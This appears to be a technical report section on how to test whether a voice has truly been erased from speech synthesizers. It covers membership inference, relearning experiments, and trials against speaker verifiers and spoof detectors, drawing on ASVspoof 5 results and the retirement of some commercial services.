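A synthesizer could fail to imitate the target's voice in every test while the target's recordings still influenced its weights. A claim of data removal means that this influence is gone. The usual way to look for it is membership inference, which works because trained networks tend to predict their training examples slightly better than similar examples they weren't trained on.

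### How well a model predicts a recording

Some synthesizers represent speech as audio tokens, codes that each stand for a short stretch of sound, and generate one token at a time. Such a model also assigns a probability to every token in an existing recording. If the tokens are x₁ to xₙ and c stands for the text and the reference clip, the model's loss on the recording is

L(x) = −(1/n)·[log p(x₁ | c) + log p(x₂ | x₁, c) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁, c)]

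and a low loss means a high likelihood. For four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.125, the loss is 1.21.

A recording may have a low loss only because it is easy for any model to predict, as clear speech in a common accent is. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) describes a standard correction, which subtracts the loss of a reference model on the same data. If a reference model trained without the recording gives the third token a probability of 0.25 and the other tokens the same probabilities as the first model, its loss is 1.39. Subtracting this from the first model's loss gives −0.17, which is evidence that the first model trained on the recording.

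VoiceBox and F5-TTS don't generate tokens, and calculating an exact likelihood for them is slow. Their training loss can take its place. Evaluators mix the recording's spectrogram x₁ with random noise x₀ in a proportion t, as in training, and measure the error in the direction v that the network computes:

L(x₁) = average over t and x₀ of ‖(x₁ − x₀) − v(xₜ, t, c)‖²

The average covers only the hidden part of the spectrogram. Because the result depends on the noise, evaluators should use the same values of t and x₀ for every model they compare. In StyleTTS2, the diffusion module generates only the style vector, so the corresponding loss would miss any traces in the decoder.

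Kong, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient Membership Inference Attack for the Diffusion Model by Proximal Initialization*, tried this kind of test on Grad-TTS, an early diffusion synthesizer. They compared the plain training loss with a variant that replaces the random noise with the network's own noise estimate for the clean recording:

| Training collection | Plain loss, AUC | Plain loss, detected at 1% false positives | Variant, AUC | Variant, detected at 1% false positives |
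|---|---|---|---|---|
| LJSpeech | 0.994 | 93.6% | 0.996 | 94.2% |
| VCTK | 0.834 | 6.1% | 0.878 | 20.6% |
| LibriTTS | 0.902 | 9.1% | 0.954 | 30.0% |

On VCTK, the plain loss had a respectable AUC of 0.834, but it detected only 6 percent of the training recordings at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of unused ones. The detection rate matters more to someone who wants to prove that a developer used a particular recording. These collections are tiny compared with the 50,000 hours used to train VoiceBox, and a network can memorize a small collection more easily.

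### Building the test

To test an erased synthesizer, evaluators need the target's training recordings, other recordings of the same person that no model trained on, and comparison models trained in the same way but without the target. Three comparisons are then possible:

| Comparison | What a difference in loss suggests |
|---|---|
| Training recordings against unused ones, both on the tested synthesizer | Memory of particular recordings, if the two sets are equally easy to predict |
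| Training recordings, on the tested synthesizer against the comparison models | Influence of those recordings, of any kind |
| Unused recordings, on the tested synthesizer against the comparison models | Influence that extends to the person's voice in general |

For the last two comparisons, a suitable score for each recording is

z(x) = (average loss of the comparison models − loss of the tested synthesizer) / standard deviation of the comparison models' losses

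Evaluators would calculate this score for recordings of many people who do not appear in any training data and set a threshold that 1 percent of those recordings exceed. They would then report the share of the target speaker's recordings that score above the threshold.

Kim and colleagues have one comparison model, the VoiceBox they retrained without the ten targets, but evaluators can't estimate from a single model how much the loss varies between training runs. Evaluators could partly correct for this by subtracting the change in loss for people who were in neither version's training data. Finding unused recordings may also be difficult. Kim and colleagues kept five minutes of each target's speech out of the unlearning, but they don't say that it was also kept out of the original training.

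Teacher-guided unlearning trains VoiceBox to continue the target's speech in a different voice, so its loss on the target's real recordings should rise well above that of a model never trained on them. An unusually high loss is also a trace, because it shows that somebody trained the synthesizer to treat this person's speech differently, but a test that looks only for low losses would miss it. If the target was never in the original training data, the erasure would create a trace where there was none. A test of data removal therefore has to check for losses that are either unusually high or unusually low relative to the comparison models.

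The closest published example comes from speech recognition. *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* describes a recognizer from which the researchers tried to remove five speakers. They trained a simple classifier to tell from the recognizer's internal representations whether it had trained on a speaker, and applied it to unused recordings of the five:

| Recognizer | Membership score | Word error rate on the five speakers |
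|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.1 | 8.9% |
| Retrained without the five speakers | 52.7 | 11.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 64.4 | 99.6% |
| Random labels | 47.6 | 7.6% |
| SCRUB | 43.0 | 99.6% |
| SAID, the paper's own method | 52.6 | 9.6% |

SCRUB has the lowest score, but lower is not always better. Its score is 9.7 points from the retrained recognizer's, while the original recognizer's is only 7.4 points away. Gradient ascent, which Kim and colleagues call negative gradient, made the five speakers look more like training speakers than before. SAID almost exactly matches retraining, but the agreement may be partly luck because the comparison used five speakers and apparently a single retrained model.

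The same experiment shows why a comparison model is necessary. In the recognizer's early layers, the classifier was right more than 80 percent of the time even for the retrained version, which had never trained on the five speakers, so the classifier must have been using ordinary acoustic differences between people. In the sixth layer, its accuracy was 75 percent for the original and 52 percent for the retrained version, and only a gap like this is evidence that the original trained on those speakers.

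Recording conditions can also produce false traces. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models*, tested models that answer questions about audio. As a control, they trained "blind" classifiers to separate training recordings from test recordings without using the audio language models. On LibriSpeech, a blind classifier with access to basic acoustic features reached an AUC of 0.998, while the real attack reached 0.938 on one model and 0.709 on the other. On two collections where the blind classifiers did no better than chance, the attacks were also near chance, with AUCs between 0.49 and 0.52.

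In the existing erasure experiments, Kim and colleagues took their target speakers from LibriHeavy and their retained test speakers from LibriSpeech. This is a serious problem because a difference in loss between the two groups could come solely from differences between the collections. Evaluators should first test whether a blind classifier, which has no access to the synthesizer, can tell the groups apart. If it can, they should find better-matched recordings.

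### Testing a person instead of a clip

People who want their voice removed rarely know which of their recordings a developer used. *SLMIA-SR* (Chen, Zhang and Song, 2023) therefore tests for the speaker instead of the recording. Its attack determines whether a speaker recognition model trained on any speech by a given person, even if none of the available clips were used in training. A model should be better at grouping a person's recordings together and separating them from other people's if that person was in its training data. The attack measures both tendencies with 103 features. To learn how these features differ between training speakers and others, the researchers trained a substitute model on speakers they chose.

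The attack detected 10.2 percent of training speakers on average, at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, using ten clips per person that were not in the training data. A positive result is strong evidence that the model trained on that speaker, raising a prior probability of 50 percent to 99 percent. A negative result lowers it only to 47 percent, because the attack misses about nine in ten training speakers at this false-positive rate.

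Pooling many clips can reveal an influence that is invisible in any one of them. Suppose training lowers the loss by δ standard deviations per clip. The average over n independent clips then lies

z = δ·√n

standard errors from where it would be without training. With δ = 0.1, a single clip is almost useless, but 400 clips give z = 2. This assumes that the evaluators know the expected average exactly. If they have to estimate it from another 400 clips, z is only 1.4.

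Clips from one session share a microphone, a room and a mood, so they are not independent. If each session contributes m clips whose losses have a correlation of ρ, the same correction applies as for repeated outputs of one target:

z = δ·√(n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ))

The table shows how often a test with a 1 percent false-positive rate would detect a shift of 0.1, first with independent clips and then with 20 clips per session and a correlation of 0.1:

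| Clips | z, independent | Detected, independent | z, shared sessions | Detected, shared sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 9% | 0.6 | 4% |
| 400 | 2.0 | 37% | 1.2 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 80% | 1.9 | 32% |

If all the clips came from a single session, z could not exceed δ/√ρ, or about 0.3, no matter how many clips there were. Ten short recordings from ten different days are therefore more useful than an hour of recording from one day.

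Pooling clips doesn't remove differences between people. If one person's speech is easier to predict than average, their average loss stays low however many clips are pooled, and this can look like a trace of training. Subtracting the comparison models' losses on the same clips removes most of this effect. The false-positive rate must also be calculated over speakers, not clips. To measure a rate of 1 percent, evaluators need at least several hundred speakers who were not in the training data, so thousands of clips from 20 speakers are not enough.

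### Results on synthesizers and other audio models

No membership test of an erased synthesizer seems to have been published, and Kim and colleagues report none for theirs. The closest experiments involve ordinary synthesizers fine-tuned on a small set of voices. In *Hearing the Whispers*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned F5-TTS, XTTS-v2 and CosyVoice2 on two collections of British and other English speech, using up to 5,000 utterances. Their attack, which needs no access to the weights, gives the synthesizer a clip and its transcript, then measures how closely the output resembles the clip.

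To test for a speaker, the researchers joined several such outputs together and computed a similarity score with a verifier. The AUC was above 0.8 for all three synthesizers. On CosyVoice2, the detection rate at 1 percent false positives rose from about 47 percent with one recording of the person to 82 percent with three and 95 percent with seven to nine. Each test used only 50 speakers, some of whom were in the training data. The 1 percent false-positive rate therefore comes from repeatedly sampling the few who were not, and it may not hold for other people.

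One attack tests for a particular recording by comparing the synthesizer's output with the original frame by frame. It detected 28 percent of training recordings at a 1 percent false positive rate, and it still worked when the recordings left out of training came from the same speakers. In CosyVoice2, traces of speakers and traces of individual recordings seem to be in different parts of the model. Fine-tuning only the acoustic decoder, which turns tokens into a spectrogram, made speakers almost as easy to detect as fine-tuning the whole model did. Fine-tuning only the part that predicts tokens made individual recordings easier to detect than speakers.

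The speaker test would be misleading on an erased synthesizer because it scores how closely the output resembles the speaker's voice, and so would only measure suppression again. Any method that suppresses the target's voice lowers that score, so the target would look like someone the synthesizer had never trained on, even if traces of their recordings remained in the weights.

It also works on fine-tuned synthesizers, where conditions are favourable because a few dozen voices dominate the last stage of training. Even there, training speakers' similarity scores were only about 0.04 higher than other people's. Kim and colleagues' retraining experiment suggests a smaller effect when a target is one of 7,000 speakers, since leaving the ten targets out lowered their average similarity by only 0.021.

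For large models in general, single clips reveal little. Proboszcz, Korszun and colleagues (2025), in *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models*, tested generators of sound effects and music. They also pooled the scores of many clips and used a t-test to compare the average with that of unused clips, at a significance level of 1 percent:

| Model | Training data | Best AUC for one clip | Clips needed when pooled | Length of those clips |
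|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioGen | 4,000 hours | 0.553 | 900 | 2.5 hours |
| AudioLDM2 | 29,500 hours | 0.548 | 300 | 50 minutes |
| TANGO | about 130 hours | 0.705 | 20 | 3 minutes |

Kim and colleagues' targets had an average of 20 minutes of speech each, or about 120 ten-second clips. If VoiceBox leaks as little as AudioLDM2 does, 120 clips are too few to detect traces of one target. The ten targets together have about 1,200 clips, which might be enough to establish whether traces of the group remain.

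Detection is harder still when the tester doesn't know how the developer used a recording. In *AudioTrace*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three audio language models on some of 1,285 YouTube recordings, paired with questions and answers that the tester could not see. Existing detection methods did little better than chance. The researchers then had the model generate its own questions about each recording and measured its confidence in the answers, which raised the AUC to about 0.60. Testers should have less trouble with synthesizers, because developers train them on transcripts and anyone can transcribe a recording.

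Dong and colleagues argue that audio language models remember the combination of a voice and its words. On the VoxPopuli collection, their attack had AUCs of 0.62 and 0.68 for the two models, and fell to chance when they replaced the original voice with a synthetic one reading the same text. But a blind acoustic classifier also had an AUC of 0.67 on this collection, and resynthesis removes the recording differences along with the voice. The attack could therefore have fallen to chance even if the models had no memory of the speaker.

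### Relearning an erased voice

Another way to look for traces is to train the synthesizer on the target's voice again and see how fast it learns. If the weights still contain something specific to the target, relearning should take less training than learning the voice for the first time. With T as the number of steps needed to reach a given similarity score, the saving is

1 − T(erased) / T(control)

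If the erased synthesizer needed 2,000 steps and a suitable control needed 5,000, the saving would be 0.6.

Kim and colleagues retrained the erased VoiceBox on the ten target speakers, in the only published relearning test of an erased synthesizer found so far. With 15 minutes of speech per target, the targets' similarity score returned to 0.735, while the retained speakers' score fell to 0.303. With one minute, the targets' score stayed at 0.162. The retained speakers' word error rate rose from 2.5 percent to 4.2 and 4.6 percent.

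The researchers interpret the first result as a new model that speaks only in the targets' voices, rather than as a recovery. The loss of the other voices fits this interpretation, but that loss doesn't show that the targets' original recordings made no difference. A network that retained traces of those recordings could also lose the other voices, and would reach that state sooner.

To test whether a trace of the target speakers survives erasure, the researchers would need to give the same further training to a model that was never trained on those speakers. Their retrained VoiceBox is such a model, but it can already copy the ten target voices, so they would first have to suppress those voices with teacher-guided unlearning. They could then train both erased models on the same recordings and compare how quickly they relearn the voices. Faster relearning by the model originally trained on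 the targets would be evidence of a surviving trace. A control that takes less work would be to suppress a group of speakers from outside the training data and measure how quickly the model relearns them, but each group would need many speakers because some voices are probably easier to learn than others.

Kim and colleagues give only one score for each run, so neither run shows how fast the voices came back. The runs also differ in both the amount of speech and the length of training, with 36,250 steps for 15 minutes of speech and 14,500 for one minute. If each batch held 75 seconds of audio, as in the unlearning, the first run went through its recordings about 3,000 times and the second about 18,000 times. The failure with one minute may therefore be overfitting, where a network learns a few recordings so closely that it can do little else. With the same minute of speech, a competent attacker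 would stop earlier, change fewer weights or mix in other people's speech to preserve the model's ability to copy voices.

Kim, Kang and colleagues found that a suppressed voice returned while the model was being trained on other people's voices. This is stronger evidence that suppression doesn't last, but it isn't evidence that traces of the speaker's recordings survived, because VoiceBox's general ability to copy voices it wasn't trained on is enough to explain the return.

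### What a pass or a failure means for each claim

| Claim | If a test finds a trace | If a test finds no trace |
|---|---|---|
| Data removal | The claim is false, provided the controls are sound | Supports the claim only as far as the test could have detected a trace |
| Ordinary suppression | No bearing, since a trace need not be audible | No bearing, since the synthesizer may copy the voice anyway |
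| Full suppression | No direct bearing, though it may suggest where to search | No bearing |
| Durability | Counts against the claim if the trace speeds up relearning | Little bearing, since the voice can return without a trace |

If someone manages to recover the voice, the erasure is not durable against an attacker with the same recordings and computing power, whether or not the recovery relied on traces left in the model. A failed attempt does not establish durability, because a different attempt might succeed.

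Some methods need no test of data removal because they leave all or part of the synthesizer unchanged. TruS and the filter don't change the weights, so every trace in the original synthesizer remains. The poisoning methods for StyleTTS2 retrain only the diffusion module, not the decoder. Even teacher-guided unlearning changes only VoiceBox's main network. It doesn't change the vocoder, which Kim and colleagues also trained on LibriHeavy, the collection that contains the targets.

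Even when a method changes all the relevant weights, a statistical test may be too weak to confirm that the data's influence is gone. Suppose the original trace was a shift of 0.1 standard deviations per clip, and the average shift across 400 independent clips is zero after erasure. The 90 percent confidence interval still runs from −0.08 to 0.08, so most of the trace could remain. Narrowing the interval to ±0.01, a tenth of the original trace, would take about 27,000 clips, or 75 hours of speech at ten seconds each. Few people have recorded that much, so a developer who claims data removal would do better to retrain without the recordings and let an auditor check the training records.

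## Trials against deployed speaker verification and spoof detection

One reason to erase a voice is that an impostor might use a copy of it to get through a bank's telephone login. A well-protected login has two checks, and callers must pass both. The speaker verifier compares the caller's voice with recordings the customer made when enrolling. The spoof detector judges whether the audio is live human speech or synthetic, regardless of who is speaking.

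Erasing a voice should change the speaker verifier's result but not the spoof detector's. The output is still synthetic, so a good detector rejects it whether it sounds like the target or a stranger. Nobody appears to have published a trial of an erased synthesizer against a login that uses both, and none of the three main erasure studies appears to use a spoof detector.

### Recording the two decisions separately

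To run a trial, evaluators would enrol the target from real recordings, with the consent of both the target and the login's operator. They would then submit several kinds of recording to the target's account over the same channel and note each gate's decision. The results might look like this (the figures are invented, and the last column assumes that the two decisions are independent):

| Recording | Verifier accepts | Detector passes | Both |
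|---|---|---|---|
| New real recordings of the target | 97% | 98% | 95% |
| Original synthesizer's copies of the target | 90% | 2% | 1.8% |
| Erased synthesizer's outputs for the target's clips | 3% | 2% | 0.06% |
| Original synthesizer's copies of unrelated people | 3% | 2% | 0.06% |

The verifier's decisions show a successful erasure. It accepted 90 percent of the copies before erasure and 3 percent afterwards, the same rate as for unrelated people. The share of copies that pass both the verifier and the detector is almost useless for measuring erasure, because it can't exceed the lower of the two pass rates. The detector passes only 2 percent of synthetic speech, so the login would reject at least 98 percent of the synthesizer's outputs whether or not the voice had been erased, even if the copies were near-perfect.

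Detecting a partial erasure by comparing joint rates before and after the change requires many outputs. If an erasure only half works, so that the verifier still accepts 45 percent of the outputs, the joint rate falls from 1.8 to 0.9 percent. Evaluators would need about 2,600 outputs from each synthesizer for an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. If they could see the verifier's decisions, about 15 from each would be enough.

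The joint rate can also fall when the voice hasn't changed. If a change to the synthesizer left the voice intact but added an artefact that cut the detector's pass rate from 2 to 0.1 percent, the joint rate would be 0.09 percent, nearly as low as after the successful erasure. This could happen in practice because several erasure methods make speech slightly worse, and the triplet loss on StyleTTS2 makes it much worse.

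Independence between the verifier's and the detector's decisions is also an assumption. If the few outputs that get past the detector are the ones that still resemble the target, the joint rate could stay at 1.8 percent even if the verifier's acceptance rate fell from 90 to 3 percent. Evaluators therefore need both systems' decisions on every recording, as well as the two totals.

### Combined cost measures

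Researchers who build voice logins have good reason to evaluate the speaker verifier and the spoof detector together. *Tandem Assessment of Spoofing Countermeasures and Automatic Speaker Verification* (2020) criticizes rating detectors by equal error rate alone, because that rate doesn't account for the application's needs or the detector's effect on the verifier. A detector that catches every clone but rejects a tenth of genuine customers may be worse for a bank than no detector.

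The tandem detection cost function, introduced in *t-DCF* (2018), puts a price on the errors of the whole login. Let m₁ and m₂ be the shares of genuine callers that the verifier and the detector wrongly reject, f the share of real strangers that the verifier accepts, and v and d the shares of synthetic recordings that pass the verifier and the detector. The login then makes three kinds of error:

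genuine callers turned away = 1 − (1 − m₁)·(1 − m₂)

real strangers admitted = f·(1 − m₂)

synthetic recordings admitted = v·d

The t-DCF multiplies each error rate by the cost of the error and the expected share of callers to whom it applies, then adds the results. The measure assumes that the speaker verifier and spoof detector make independent decisions, as *An initial investigation on optimizing tandem speaker verification and countermeasure systems* (2020) explains, and the products are correct only if they do.

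Some newer systems produce a single score for "the right person, speaking live", so they have no separate rates to multiply. Shim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *a-DCF*, proposed a version that needs only the final decisions and therefore works for any design. With the costs and caller shares that Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *ASVspoof 5*, chose for a public competition, it is

a-DCF = 1.58·(genuine callers turned away) + 0.16·(real strangers admitted) + 0.84·(synthetic recordings admitted)

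These weights assume that 94.05 percent of callers are genuine, 0.95 percent are real strangers and 5 percent use synthetic speech, and that admitting an impostor is ten times as bad as turning away a customer. A login that admits everybody has an a-DCF of 1.

In the invented trial, the login turns away 5 percent of genuine callers. If it also admits 1 percent of real strangers, the measure gives:

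| Change | a-DCF |
|---|---|
| None | 0.096 |
| Successful erasure of the voice | 0.081 |
| Added artefact, voice unchanged | 0.081 |
| Login turns away 4 percent of genuine callers instead of 5, voice unchanged | 0.080 |

These improvements are worth about the same to a bank, and the a-DCF correctly scores them that way. But only one of them involves erasing a voice, so a lower a-DCF does not prove erasure. The t-DCF has the same limitation, because v·d is the same whether the voice has changed or the speech has become easier to detect.

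Competitions also usually report the minimum cost, which organizers find by choosing the best threshold after seeing the results. A comparison before and after erasure needs a fixed threshold, but the threshold could change between the two tests if evaluators calculated a minimum for each synthesizer.

### Verifiers and detectors in ASVspoof 5

The fifth ASVspoof competition shows how differently speaker verifiers and spoof detectors respond to the same synthetic speech. Its main test contains about 139,000 real recordings of 737 people and 542,000 imitations made with 16 methods. Before the competition, the organizers tested an ECAPA-TDNN verifier and AASIST, an established spoof detector, on each method separately.

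The verifier's equal error rate in the table below measures how well it separates the target's real recordings from the imitations. The middle column converts this into a rough acceptance rate at the threshold where the verifier accepts 5.2 percent of real strangers. The conversion assumes that all groups of scores are normally distributed with equal spread.

| Voice compared with the target | Verifier, equal error rate | Estimated acceptance by the verifier | Detector, equal error rate |
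|---|---|---|---|
| Real strangers | 5.2% | 5% | – |
| DiffVC, a voice converter | 10.0% | 17% | 21.0% |
| XTTS, a zero-shot synthesizer | 31.9% | 75% | 8.9% |
| YourTTS, a zero-shot synthesizer | 38.4% | 85% | 32.1% |
| ZMM-TTS, a zero-shot synthesizer | 44.6% | 91% | 16.4% |
| MaryTTS, which joins pieces of the target's real recordings | 49.8% | 95% | 60.0% |

XTTS is a real example of the problem with joint rates. The verifier would accept about three quarters of its copies, but AASIST detected it more easily than any of the other 15 methods. A login that uses both checks would therefore block most of its output, even though XTTS copies voices well and has had none erased.

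MaryTTS, the oldest technology in the table, did best against both speaker verification and spoof detection. The detector's rate of 60 percent means it tended to rate the imitations as more genuine than real speech, although people can hear the joins. More capable detectors reversed this result. In a fuller analysis of the ASVspoof 5 competition, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) report that, for entrants who used large pretrained speech models, MaryTTS was among the easiest methods to detect and the YourTTS system in the table was the hardest.

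A trial, like a listening test, must include the synthesizer before erasure. Another version of YourTTS, which a contributor trained for the competition's development set, had an equal error rate of 1.5 percent against the verifier, compared with 1.9 percent for real strangers in that set. Its imitations were no closer to the target than other people's voices, so there was nothing to erase.

The organizers' verifier had a minimum a-DCF of 0.69 without a detector. The best combined verifier and detector reached 0.28 when entrants could train only on specified data, and less than 0.08 when they could use pretrained models. The synthetic recordings were the same throughout, so all of this improvement came from the defences.

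In some of the leading systems, how closely a voice matches the target hardly affects the result once the spoof detector's score drops. One of the top three systems with pretrained models raised the detector's score to the power of 1,000 before multiplying it by the verifier's score. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, a detector score of 0.99 becomes 0.00004, so a perfect copy of the target and a stranger's voice both score close to zero.

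### How far a detector's error rate carries over

In the invented trial, the detector passes 2 percent of synthetic speech, but a developer can't take such a figure from a competition and apply it to an erased synthesizer. Wang and colleagues invited the teams behind the five best detectors built with pretrained models to run them on other collections, and four accepted. The equal error rates were 3.3 to 4.3 percent on a sample from ASVspoof 5, 10 to 27 percent on samples from earlier competitions, and 7 to 15 percent on internet recordings of celebrities and politicians. Evaluators therefore have to measure the pass rate on the particular synthesizer's output, before and after erasure.

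The threshold can matter even more than the quality of the detector. The winning detector had an equal error rate of 2.6 percent, but at the organizers' preset threshold it passed every synthetic recording. The organizers had calculated this threshold for scores that are log-likelihood ratios of live to synthetic speech. Under their assumed error costs and caller shares, a login system should accept any recording that scores above −log(1.9), or about −0.64. The winning detector gave scores between 0 and 1, so every recording was above the threshold. Converting each score y to log(y / (1 − y)) largely corrected the problem. The third-placed team had calibrated its scores beforehand. On the competition's cost measure for detectors, where passing every recording gives a value of 1, its detector got 0.14 at the preset threshold and 0.09 at the best one.

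Audio compression and phone transmission make both speaker verification and spoof detection less accurate. The verifier's equal error rate for real people was 2.2 percent on unprocessed recordings and 6.0 percent on recordings the organizers had passed through codecs and simulated phone lines. Spoof detectors had the most trouble with Encodec, a neural network that compresses audio, because it leaves traces in real speech that resemble a synthesizer's. A change in how a phone company compresses calls could therefore alter a trial's results as much as a change in the synthesizer.

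### What a deployed service adds and hides

Testing against a deployed service has some advantages over a laboratory test. The service's verifier is independent if the synthesizer's developer neither helped build it nor used it to tune the erasure. The recordings pass through a real phone line or app, and the operator has chosen the acceptance threshold with real losses at stake. If the service accepts most of the original synthesizer's copies of the voice but accepts the outputs made after erasure no more often than unrelated voices, the erasure has removed a practical risk, at least for that service.

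But most of what evaluators need is usually hidden from callers. A caller who fails to get in may not learn which gate was responsible. Evaluators who see only the final decision can still estimate how much of the verifier's excess acceptance the erasure removed:

share removed = (before − after) / (before − unrelated)

With joint rates of 1.8 percent before, 0.9 percent after and 0.06 percent for unrelated voices, the share removed is about 52 percent. The verifier's own rates of 90, 45 and 3 percent give the same result. The estimate is valid only if the verifier and detector decide independently and the detector flags all three groups at the same rate, and a caller can't check either condition. Asking the operator for a log of both decisions is much better.

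Retry limits make it difficult to test large samples. If an account locks after three failures, 2,600 outputs would require more than 850 separate sessions, and the operator would have to reset the account after each. The limit also protects well against impostors. Even with copies from the original synthesizer, an impostor would have only a 5 percent chance of getting in within three independent attempts. Removing the limit therefore makes the test a better measure of resemblance but a less realistic measure of risk.

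Operators can update their models without notice. If evaluators tested the original synthesizer in March and the erased one in June, a new detector could account for the whole difference in results. They can avoid this by submitting all the recordings during the same period in random order. Some services may also consider the caller's phone number or device, so evaluators should keep both the same throughout.

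### Commercial services

Evaluators can't plan a new trial around Microsoft's or AWS's speaker recognition service, because the announced retirement dates for both have passed. Microsoft set September 30, 2025 as the retirement date for speaker recognition in Azure, its cloud platform (*What is speaker recognition?*). AWS said that customers of its call-centre service would lose access to Voice ID after May 20, 2026, and that it planned to stop accepting new customers a year earlier (*Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer*).

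These retirements are weak evidence about voice cloning. Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* (2025) quotes Simon Marchand, a fraud and biometrics consultant, who attributed the decision to Amazon's lack of expertise and commitment. Amazon also recommended a replacement from Pindrop, a voice security company, so it was not advising customers to give up on voice login.

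Voice ID would have suited a two-gate trial unusually well. AWS's documentation page *VoiceSpoofingRisk* describes a separate score from 0 to 100 for the likelihood that a voice was fake, so evaluators with access to a customer's system could have distinguished a failed voice match from detected synthesis. However, the customer also chose the threshold for accepting a speaker, anywhere from 0 to 100, according to AWS's *AuthenticationConfiguration*. A claim that Voice ID had rejected a synthesizer's output after the voice was erased would have meant little without stating that threshold.

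The rates from ASVspoof 5 come from research systems and may not apply to commercial products. To be useful as evidence of erasure, a report of a commercial test should include the service's name, the test dates, the thresholds, the number of attempts and the retry rules. It should also include how often the speaker verifier and the spoof detector each accepted real recordings of the target, the original synthesizer's copies of the target's voice, and unrelated synthetic voices.

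Researchers could run a first version of the trial without a commercial partner, because the ASVspoof organizers have published the code for their baseline systems. They would need only to score existing outputs from the synthesizers before and after erasure, along with new recordings of the target speakers. For TruS, they should replace the organizers' verifier with one that doesn't use ECAPA-TDNN, because Lee and colleagues used a model of that type to develop and test the method.
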